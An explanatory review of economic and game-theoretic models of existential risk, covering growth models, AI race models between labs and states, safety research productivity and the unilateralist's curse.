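Their simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, and technology that grows by 2 percent a year. The hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year in 2024 and rises until roughly 2049, when the planner begins to restrict consumption. As of 2024, the chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. The two economists chose some of the values partly to make the curve easy to see, so this figure is an illustration rather than a forecast.

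They then instantly move the world forward by ten years, multiplying technology in 2024 by about 1.22. The hazard rate rises by 22 percent, but the world skips a decade of risk, which reduces H by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain from a very large acceleration. In the simulation, H from 2024 onwards is about 0.43. More than nine-tenths of it comes after the hazard rate has peaked, because the rate falls by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run. If the leap left the world even 3 percent more dangerous from then on, say because institutions had less time to prepare, it would lower the chance of survival. A permanently higher growth rate would matter more. With these parameter values, survival requires technology to keep growing faster than the fifth power of time, however wisely the planner behaves.

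The argument offers little support for leaving new technology unregulated. In the model, growth reduces risk largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner. The planner eventually gives up almost all of the consumption that technology would make possible, although actual consumption still grows. Aschenbrenner and Trammell say their results do not support the view, which they think some readers may find in Andreessen's manifesto, that society should never accept such limits.

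### Danger from the step itself

In the models so far, the danger comes from being at a certain level of technology. A reader commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner announced his first draft, suggested that it might instead come from making new discoveries. Nick Bostrom had compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball means disaster. On that view, faster growth would only bring the same discoveries sooner. Trammell agreed that the hazard also depends on "experiments that might go wrong", which the early model left out.

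The 2024 version adds them by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the number of years, so H stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by four, so H doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster is still safer.

When a planner responds to the danger, faster development prompts more safety effort, and a brief acceleration lowers H as long as ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. This threshold applies only once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, which happens around 2049 in the simulation. Before then, the threshold is still 1.

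The formula also makes speed look better than it is, as Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge. They assume that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, as when a city monitors its wastewater for new diseases, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They describe the analysis as "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Aschenbrenner and Trammell claim that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business writer's commentary, there can be a limit to how fast the world should go if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but the safest growth rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

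Even if the safest growth rate is positive, it could be faster or slower than today's, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that at today's speed, time spent at dangerous levels contributes 0.10 to H and the steps between levels contribute 0.025. Doubling the speed halves the first figure and, with ζ = 2, doubles the second, so H falls from 0.125 to 0.10. At four times today's speed, H is back at 0.125, and it keeps rising at higher speeds. If the two starting figures are swapped, the safest speed is half of today's. The claim that the safest growth rate is positive is therefore a good argument against stopping growth for ever, but a weak one against slowing it down.

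2PM concludes that risk is "outrun", which goes well beyond the passage it quotes. Whether growth outruns risk depends on how much of the danger comes from existing technology. In the discussion under leopold's post, Trammell guessed that stopping growth would lower a current hazard of 1 percent a century only to about 0.8 percent, since nuclear stockpiles and climate instability would remain. The reader who had raised the urn thought that most of this century's danger lies in AI and engineered pandemics that do not exist yet. Trammell did not dispute that the hazard would rise later in the century, so they disagreed less than it first appeared. The later hazard is the relevant one for a race to build a new technology, though.

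The economist Chad Jones also considers transition risk but recommends more caution. In his models ζ is 1, so speed makes no difference to total risk, but society can avoid the risk of the remaining steps by stopping. When γ is above 1, it is best to stop at some finite level of technology. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! that broadly favours speed, summarizes the argument of his paper on AI and existential risk: people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic benefits alone, and even infinite wealth might not justify the gamble. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger of death.

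If extra consumption soon loses its value, a rich society will spend heavily on safety, but it also has less to gain from taking risks to become richer. The same feature of human preferences therefore supports both arguments. Which effect matters more depends on whether technological stagnation is safe, and Aschenbrenner and Trammell object that earlier models assume it is.

### Whether wealth can buy this kind of safety

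The philosopher David Thorstad rejected an earlier version of the Kuznets curve from 2020, although he thought it was the best available argument that the present danger is temporary. Riley Harris's *Summary* for the Global Priorities Institute (2023) sets out Thorstad's objections. That version attributed risk to consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials, regardless of how much they consume.

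Aschenbrenner and Trammell reply that their current model withstands this criticism because better technology directly raises the hazard rate in it unless policy changes. That answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but the difficulty reappears in the condition that β is greater than α. The model still implies that better technology makes society safer if consumption is held constant, because society can devote all the extra capacity to protection. This is plausible for reactors, which a government can ban or make safer. But a terrorist with a gene synthesizer does not obey the planner, and giving up consumption may do little to stop them.

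Thorstad also doubted that more work on safety would always be enough. For example, people can reduce the risk of an asteroid collision only a little with current technology, and reducing it further would require ways of deflecting asteroids. But miners and armed forces would probably use the same methods, which could make a collision more likely.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by the economist Matt Clancy, compares what faster science adds to health and income with the damage from engineered pandemics that science may make possible. The returns are strongly positive if one sets aside the small chance that such a pandemic ends civilization. If one includes it, the answer depends on whose forecasts of that chance one accepts and how much one values the distant future. Forecasters disagree widely, so the estimate does not settle whether to accelerate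 science.

Clancy accepts that societies put safety ahead of growth as they get richer, and thinks the data fit this. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he sees this as a reason to take seriously the view that safety already deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. He suggests directing effort towards goals other than accelerating science, though this need not mean slowing science down.

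### A world without a single planner

The planner is the weakest part of the model as a guide to races. In a comment that a reader quoted under leopold's post, the existential risk researcher Carl Shulman said that treating policy as one collective decision by the whole world is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner who cared about everyone would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals, and would have prepared properly for a new coronavirus after SARS. But even the largest country is a small part of the world, politicians think about their terms of office, and countries fear their rivals.

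Shulman's points have different effects in the model. One is that each country counts only its own losses. With the simulation's values, the formula for the planner's choice implies that five equal countries acting separately would have a hazard rate about 3.6 times as high as a single planner would choose. This hazard would still fall at the same rate, so survival would remain possible. But if cumulative risk were 3.6 times as high throughout, the chance of survival would drop from 65 percent to about 21 percent.

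Fear of rivals does more harm, because wealth does not remove it. Suppose a country regards conquest by a rival as at least as bad as catastrophe, and that raising x, its permitted share of potential consumption, by 1 percent lowers its yearly chance of being conquered by 0.001 percentage points. In the simulation, raising x by 1 percent also raises the hazard rate by about 2 percent of its current value. When the hazard rate is 0.05 percent a year, lowering x by 1 percent therefore reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by about 0.001 percentage points and raises the chance of conquest by the same amount. The country then gains nothing from further restraint, so the hazard rate never falls below that level, however rich the country becomes, and H grows without limit.

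This extension assumes that the fear stays constant. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft that models the competitors themselves, finds that racers eventually stop once they are rich enough, but that the result is still often inefficient. So wealth may weaken some motives for racing, though this seems more likely when the competitors want money than when they fear defeat.

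Aschenbrenner and Trammell concede that if policy is not optimal, acceleration may help less or even do harm, and they cite a counterexample of their own. They add that slowing down lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh a potentially large benefit. In their simulation, though, a ten-year leap raises the probability of survival by only 0.7 percentage points, so a modest but lasting failure would cancel that gain.

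Present policy looks far from optimal. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only people alive now, implies that governments should do much more to reduce catastrophic risk. They also find that following this analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy based on concern for all future generations. This partly supports the growth model, because it suggests that an impatient planner would be good enough, but it also shows that existing governments fall far short of that planner.

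*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the earlier model, concluded that the model should not change readers' views much. Trammell himself contributed to the review. That conclusion still seems about right for races. The model gives a good reason to doubt that slower progress is always safer, but it shows that wealth increases safety only where somebody can impose restraint on everyone.

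### How productive safety research must be

In the growth model, a planner can buy safety immediately by giving up consumption. But when safety depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, money is not enough, because research takes time. Gan (2026) works out how much time an AI developer would need in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a regulator who makes two promises. One is to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, defined here as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The other is to keep each stage of development from arriving more than a certain number of months late, so that a rival doesn't take the lead. The developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making its systems more capable, and safety research.

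Slowing down is not automatically safer in this model either, because it prolongs exposure to each dangerous system. Delay helps only if safety research produces better protections in the extra time.

Gan's main scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as estimates from data. They may be badly wrong, but they make it possible to see what the two promises require:

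- Without protection, the final system would have about 57 times the permitted hazard. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
- If all computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months in the scenario. The whole task takes at least 17.2 months.
- The deadline allows 12 months of delay on top of the original 18, which makes 30 months in all.

If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, the halvings would take more than 34 months. The productivity required is actually higher than 57 percent, because the developer also needs computing power to build the systems.

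Gan proposes that the developer first put everything into safety research and then follow its original development path. In the scenario, computing power quadruples each year, so a developer that starts a year late can match its original pace with one-eighth of its computing power instead of one-half and use much of the rest for more safety research. The productivity this plan needs is at most 21 percent above the minimum that any policy would need. At that level of productivity, one version of the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers lose all of the value of the services they would have received in the first two years, and 13 percent of the value over the full five years.

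If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan of this kind with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety work at the start and reduces the five-year value they receive by 4.1 percent. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, and the regulator has to set the rules before finding out.

The 12 months of permitted delay are also an assumption, based on how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. If the permitted delay were six months, the developer would have 24 months in total, and the minimum productivity would rise from 57 to 72 percent of the assumed value. Gan treats the lead as fixed and does not model the rival's decisions.

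## Race models: why competitors may not wait for safety

The growth models put a single planner in charge of everyone's safety. In race models, each competitor chooses how careful to be, and being careful slows it down. Most of these models are about AI, but they apply to any race in which the winner gains a great deal and everyone shares the danger. In the models, a better safety technique often makes the race less dangerous, but sometimes competitors respond by taking so much more risk that the danger ends up higher than before.

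### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

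A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and each of n equal teams wins with probability 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the expected loss from the added risk, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance.

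The table applies their formulas to a race with μ = 2, in which capability matters more. It gives the chance of disaster.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the danger, as one would expect. Surprisingly, so does more information about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety until the rival no longer finds it worthwhile to overtake. If enmity (e) is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

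Extra teams can, however, make the race safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 to 1.3 percent. Sharing information about capabilities can also help when μ and e are both low.

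Armstrong and colleagues do not model improvements in safety technology, but their model can easily be extended to include them, and the result depends on what the new technique does. In the race with two ignorant teams, where μ and e are 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a technique halves the speed that a team loses by being careful, both teams choose full safety and the danger disappears. If the technique instead cuts the chance of disaster at any given safety level by a fifth, each team risks less by cutting corners, so both lower their safety level from 0.5 to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 60 percent. A technique of this second kind would have to remove more than half of the danger at any given safety level before it made the race safer.

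This is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made risk cheaper.

### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. In markets below a critical size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but in larger markets they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

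Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The effect on AGI's safety depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size, so money alone does not reliably lead firms to invest in safety.

It may seem odd that anyone would race for something they expect to regret. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains it with two competitors who are already racing. The leader, who deploys AGI first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system turns out to be aligned, meaning that its goals are compatible with human welfare, and the leader gets a prize V. Otherwise both competitors suffer a loss of D. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are:

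- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from catastrophe, so that loss doesn't affect a competitor's choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But the leader expects to gain overall only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region" because a rational competitor in that range deploys a system that it expects to do it more harm than good.

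With I = 1, π = 0.5 and D = 100, the competitors deploy for any prize above 2, although deployment is worthwhile only for a prize above 102. Doubling D raises the prize needed to make deployment worthwhile to 202, but the competitors still deploy for any prize above 2.

If better safety raises π to 0.9, the thresholds fall to about 1.1 and 12.2. The suicide region is much smaller and each deployment is less dangerous, but the competitors will deploy for a smaller prize.

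An advance that only one competitor has, or believes it has, works differently because it gives that competitor a reason to deploy first. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's has only 50 percent. Deploying first then seems to reduce everyone's expected loss by a tenth of D, the loss if the deployed system is misaligned, so the developer would do it even if the prize were worth nothing. The larger D is, the stronger this motive becomes. Two developers who each believe they are the safer one will both hurry, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

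Tan proposes liability for unsafe deployment, or sharing the prize so that less depends on being first. In the original example, sharing eliminates the suicide region only if the follower gets at least 49.5 percent of the prize, which would nearly abolish the race.

### When two firms hold each other back

In the models so far, competitors choose only once, but real firms can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back development so that safety work can keep up, without a government making them. They wrote their model after several heads of AI companies called for this approach, known as pacing, in September 2026.

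Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can occur only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. Pausing does not remove this risk immediately, because the firm's existing systems stay dangerous until the threshold reaches its capability.

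A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both firms advance at full speed, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. The firms discount future profit at rate r.

To compare pacing with racing, suppose both firms are exactly at the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. A profit stream that starts at 1, grows at rate k, faces hazard λ and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r + λ − k).

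- If both firms pace, they advance at speed g, profit grows at g(α − β), and there is no hazard. Each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).
- If both race, profit grows at α − β and the hazard is λ. Each firm's future is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when its denominator is no larger than racing's, that is, when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. When the hazard changes during the race, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value.

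A higher cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − g)α in growth, and it gets nothing back from a slowdown by its rival. Slowing alone therefore pays only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs create three regions:

| Speed of safety, g | Permanent pacing impossible | Racing and pacing both possible | Permanent racing breaks down |
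|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | hazard below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.0 | above 1.0 |
| 0.9 | hazard below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | above 0.2 |

A hazard of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time, and a hazard of 0.1 means about 10 percent. Firms in this example will therefore race despite a very large danger when safety advances at half the speed of unrestrained development.

In the middle region, what each firm does depends on what it expects from the other. With r = 3, g = 0.5 and an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm's future is worth 0.40 if both pace and about 0.345 if both race. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340, so it races too. Both would prefer that they pace together, but neither can make that happen alone. They can sustain pacing if each will race forever once the other starts racing, but the model does not determine whether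 they will reach that understanding.

In the highest region, pacing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by abandoning it alone), but permanent racing is not. The firms still may not slow down if they are already far above the threshold. They would have to give up a lot of growth and remain exposed to the hazard for a long time while safety caught up, so the leader keeps racing.

### Why faster safety research may not end the race

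Faster safety progress favours pacing in this model, because it lowers both cutoffs. With a constant hazard of 0.15, permanent pacing is impossible if g is 0.5, while the firms may either pace or race permanently if g is 0.9. If g is 0.95, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, and the firms cannot sustain permanent racing. This supports the optimists' view, because here competitors restrain themselves without a common rule when the remedy comes quickly enough.

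However, this assumes that the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Danger seems more likely to grow as capability gets further ahead of safety, so suppose the hazard is κ times the distance between them. Two racing firms move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g. When g is close to 1, racing brings them only slightly more growth than pacing would, but it also takes them only slightly above the threshold. Because the benefit and the danger shrink together, faster safety progress does not make racing unattractive.

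With the same values of α, β and r, permanent racing remains an equilibrium for κ up to about 7.5 when g is 0.5 and about 4.75 when g is 0.9. This limit falls towards 4 as g approaches 1. So if κ is 3, firms that expect each other to race will keep racing however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed of development.

A higher g makes the race less dangerous in the short run. With κ = 3, the chance of disaster in the first unit of time is 53 percent when g is 0.5, 14 percent when it is 0.9 and 1.5 percent when it is 0.99. But the gap between capability and safety keeps widening, so the cumulative risk grows without limit. Even with g at 0.99, the chance of disaster reaches 78 percent after ten units of time. Safety research that nearly keeps up with capability postpones the disaster, and firms still need a reason to wait for that research.

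A remedy that reduces the hazard above the threshold can also do harm. Suppose g is 0.5 and the firms are pacing at the threshold because the hazard above it is 1.2. If a new technique cuts this hazard to 0.4, the firms can no longer sustain pacing. They race, and the chance of disaster in the first unit of time rises from zero to 33 percent.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Pacing also depends on how soon each firm learns what the other is doing. AI companies often have more capable systems than the ones they have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. They assume that a rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

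If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If it is above the higher cutoff, pacing can work with any lag. In between, pacing works only with short lags, provided that the hazard stays below the higher cutoff however far above safety the firms go. With g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, it is about 0.09. Firms that want to pace may therefore gain by letting outside evaluators see what they are building.

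Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous in their model, where teams choose only once and can use information about rivals only to decide how far to cut safety. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use information to reward restraint. Disclosure therefore probably helps when competitors can still respond to what they learn, but may hurt at the very end of a race.

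The model has only two firms, and safety advances at a speed that neither can change. More competitors would make it harder to reach an understanding. But the firms also ignore the harm a disaster does to other people, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about this harm would find pacing easier.

### How far a race departs from a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and coordination. The model uses the scenario from Gan's earlier paper on deadlines, but has three competing labs instead of one developer. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

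In the scenario, racing labs complete their progress in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs all follow the rule that is best for them jointly, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 5.8 percent.

As in the earlier paper, the 75 percent and the 18 months are assumed inputs. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed for them to choose this. The model therefore shows only how much difference a common rule would make if the race were this dangerous, not how dangerous the AI race is. With 25 percent instead of 75, the rule reduces the danger to 3.8 percent.

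The labs race because delay is worth much less to each of them than to the group. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce cumulative risk, H, by 0.083. The labs as a group would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, which is enough to make up for getting their money later. A single lab would require a reduction of 0.083. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, which raises the required reduction from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The rest of the difference arises because delaying would lower its chance of winning the prize.

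| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race, 5% of computing power on safety | 50% | 75% |
| Labs race, 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Requiring every lab to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, a fivefold increase, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent, partly because the labs put all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers. If a common rule also limits the labs' speed, the same safety share lowers the chance to 4.1 percent.

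More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research produced twice as much safety knowledge, the chance of catastrophe at the original speed would fall from 75 to about 32 percent. But the labs respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 44 percent. In the cases Gan tries, this risk compensation cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

The common rule with no limit on delay is close to a ban on capability research, since it allows the labs to spend less than a thousandth of their computing power on it. They still finish because their computing power grows so fast. If the rule can delay them by no more than a year, perhaps because a foreign rival is catching up, the danger falls only to 47 percent.

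The modeled chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five. But if all the labs published every capability finding immediately, they would voluntarily slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none could get ahead and each lab's research would make everyone's systems more dangerous, including its own. This result leaves out foreign labs, which could also read the findings.

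### When better safety makes a race more dangerous

In Gan's main scenario, better safety still leaves the labs better protected. But *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) finds conditions in which better safety leaves everyone worse off.

Two states are trying to master a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Their knowledge grows randomly over time, and a state with enough knowledge can use the technology safely. Until then, it can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, where e (less than 1) is again enmity.

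In one of their examples, e is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one state starts ahead. The behaviour of the two states depends on how dangerous the powerful version is:

- If its chance of disaster is above about 20 percent, they can both hold off at first. If the laggard catches up, they use only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still holds off, but the states use the powerful version once they are level.
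- Below about 17 percent, they both use the most powerful version they have at every stage.

Suppose safety research lowers the danger of the powerful version from 22 to 16 percent. In the model, the chance that the race ends in disaster then rises from about 4 to about 17 percent. Even if research made the powerful version almost as safe as the weaker one, the chance of disaster would still be about 5 percent, because the states would use the powerful version at every opportunity.

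Better safety therefore raises the danger when competitors are currently avoiding the riskiest option, and the improvement is large enough to tempt them but too small to make up for the temptation. If they are already using the riskiest option, making it safer simply helps. This is why Stafford and colleagues reach the odd-sounding conclusion that safety research is more likely to backfire between mild rivals than between bitter ones. Bitter rivals are already taking the risk. (Lower enmity itself never raises the danger in their model.)

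The same distinction explains the milder result in Gan's model, where the labs are already racing hard and have less caution left to abandon. It also suggests preferring techniques that let careful competitors go faster, since these reduce the incentive to cut corners. Protecting careless competitors from the consequences may increase that incentive, unless the protection works very well.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would substantially reduce the danger. That would be hard to follow, since nobody knows how large a reduction is enough, and withholding a technique from competitors who were going to deploy anyway would lead to deaths. They also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is fairly effective, that state deploys early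 because it has little other chance of winning, and it becomes more careful if it catches up.

### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who favour racing often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between the two firms in which cutting safety was the better choice whatever the rival did. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this claim as central to the case for racing and rejects it. The paper argues that supporters of racing underestimate its dangers and probably overestimate its rewards, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, restraint may be in a competitor's own interest.

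An invented example shows what the disagreement turns on. Two countries can build AGI or pause. Winning is worth 10, losing costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each country 100. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent whenever anyone builds, the expected results are as follows, with A's first:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −19, −1 |
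| A builds | −1, −19 | −10, −10 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing, since building alone gives it −1 instead of 0. If B builds, A does better by building. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

Tan is right that the danger cancels out in the right-hand column, where B builds. A is then exposed to the catastrophe whether or not it builds, so making the catastrophe worse does not change A's choice. The danger does not cancel out in the left-hand column, because nobody faces it unless A builds. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, their model describes the situation before a race begins, whereas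 a competitor in a race already under way has to assume that its rival is accelerating.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that competitor A is certain its rival, B, will go ahead, but A may be less sure. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, A should pause only if it is more than 90 percent sure that B will too. With a 30 percent chance, it needs to be only about 23 percent sure. A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint easier, as long as each side thinks there is a reasonable chance that the other will hold back. The size of the danger stops mattering only when a competitor is certain that its rival will go ahead.

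The cancellation also requires the chance of catastrophe to be the same whether one competitor builds or both do. In the earlier two-firm example, each careless firm added its own accident cost. If that cost were 8 instead of 4, each firm would do better by taking care even when its rival did not, and there would be no dilemma.

Shared danger gives competitors a reason for restraint, but safety technology can weaken it. If a new technique halves the chance of catastrophe in the table to 5 percent, building alone becomes worth 4.5, and the game becomes a true prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had been pausing, and so faced no risk, would now both build and accept a 5 percent risk.

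The countries also have to agree about the danger. If A puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, B will build regardless of what A does. Once A understands this, it will build too, even if its own estimate is more accurate. Without a common rule, restraint therefore depends on the least worried competitor, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that one is hardly worried.

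## Risk from many independent actors

In the race models, competitors cut safety because a rival might win. Even without a race, danger can outgrow the remedies if many people or organizations can each cause the harm on their own. Adding firms to a race also weakens each firm's reason to be careful, but having more actors can raise the risk by itself, even when they all want what is best for everyone.

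### One mistaken optimist is enough

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy livestock farmer in Australia, imported one or two dozen rabbits from England because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of a general problem. Several actors can each take a step that affects everybody, and each decides based on its own estimate of whether the step would do good. If the step is harmful, one actor misjudging it is enough for it to happen, even though most of the others may see the harm.

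If each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5 percent, this is 40 percent for 10 actors and 64 percent for 20. The risk exists even if no actor is selfish or careless. The actors may overestimate the value of going ahead as often as they underestimate it, but the one with the most favourable estimate decides whether it happens.

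Even a few actors can create this problem. In one example from the paper, each of four actors has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning actors follow a "principle of conformity", under which each should become less willing to act alone until the group no longer acts too often. They can start by sharing information, but people who have seen the same facts often still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

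Failing that, each actor can set a higher bar for acting, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below their estimate because the winner has probably overestimated. In the paper's example, someone acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above 0, but each of four actors should wait for an estimate above 1. For an initiative whose true value is −1, the higher bar cuts the chance of anyone going ahead from 50 to 9 percent. An initiative worth +1 still goes ahead 94 percent of the time, so the group loses fairly little by being cautious.

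Actors can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. If five actors each have the same 16 percent chance of error, the harmful initiative goes ahead 58 percent of the time when any one of them may act alone, 16 percent when one appointed person decides, and 3 percent when they decide by majority vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

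The microbiologists belonged to one profession and could meet in one place. Actors who don't know of each other cannot vote, and national laws leave the same problem among countries, since the country most optimistic about a technology is the most likely to permit it. Agreements that need everyone's consent have the opposite problem, because a single mistaken refusal can block them. If each of 20 states independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good treaty, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one blocks it.

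Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them, and much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some excess boldness helped them. A reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the concession about mavericks.

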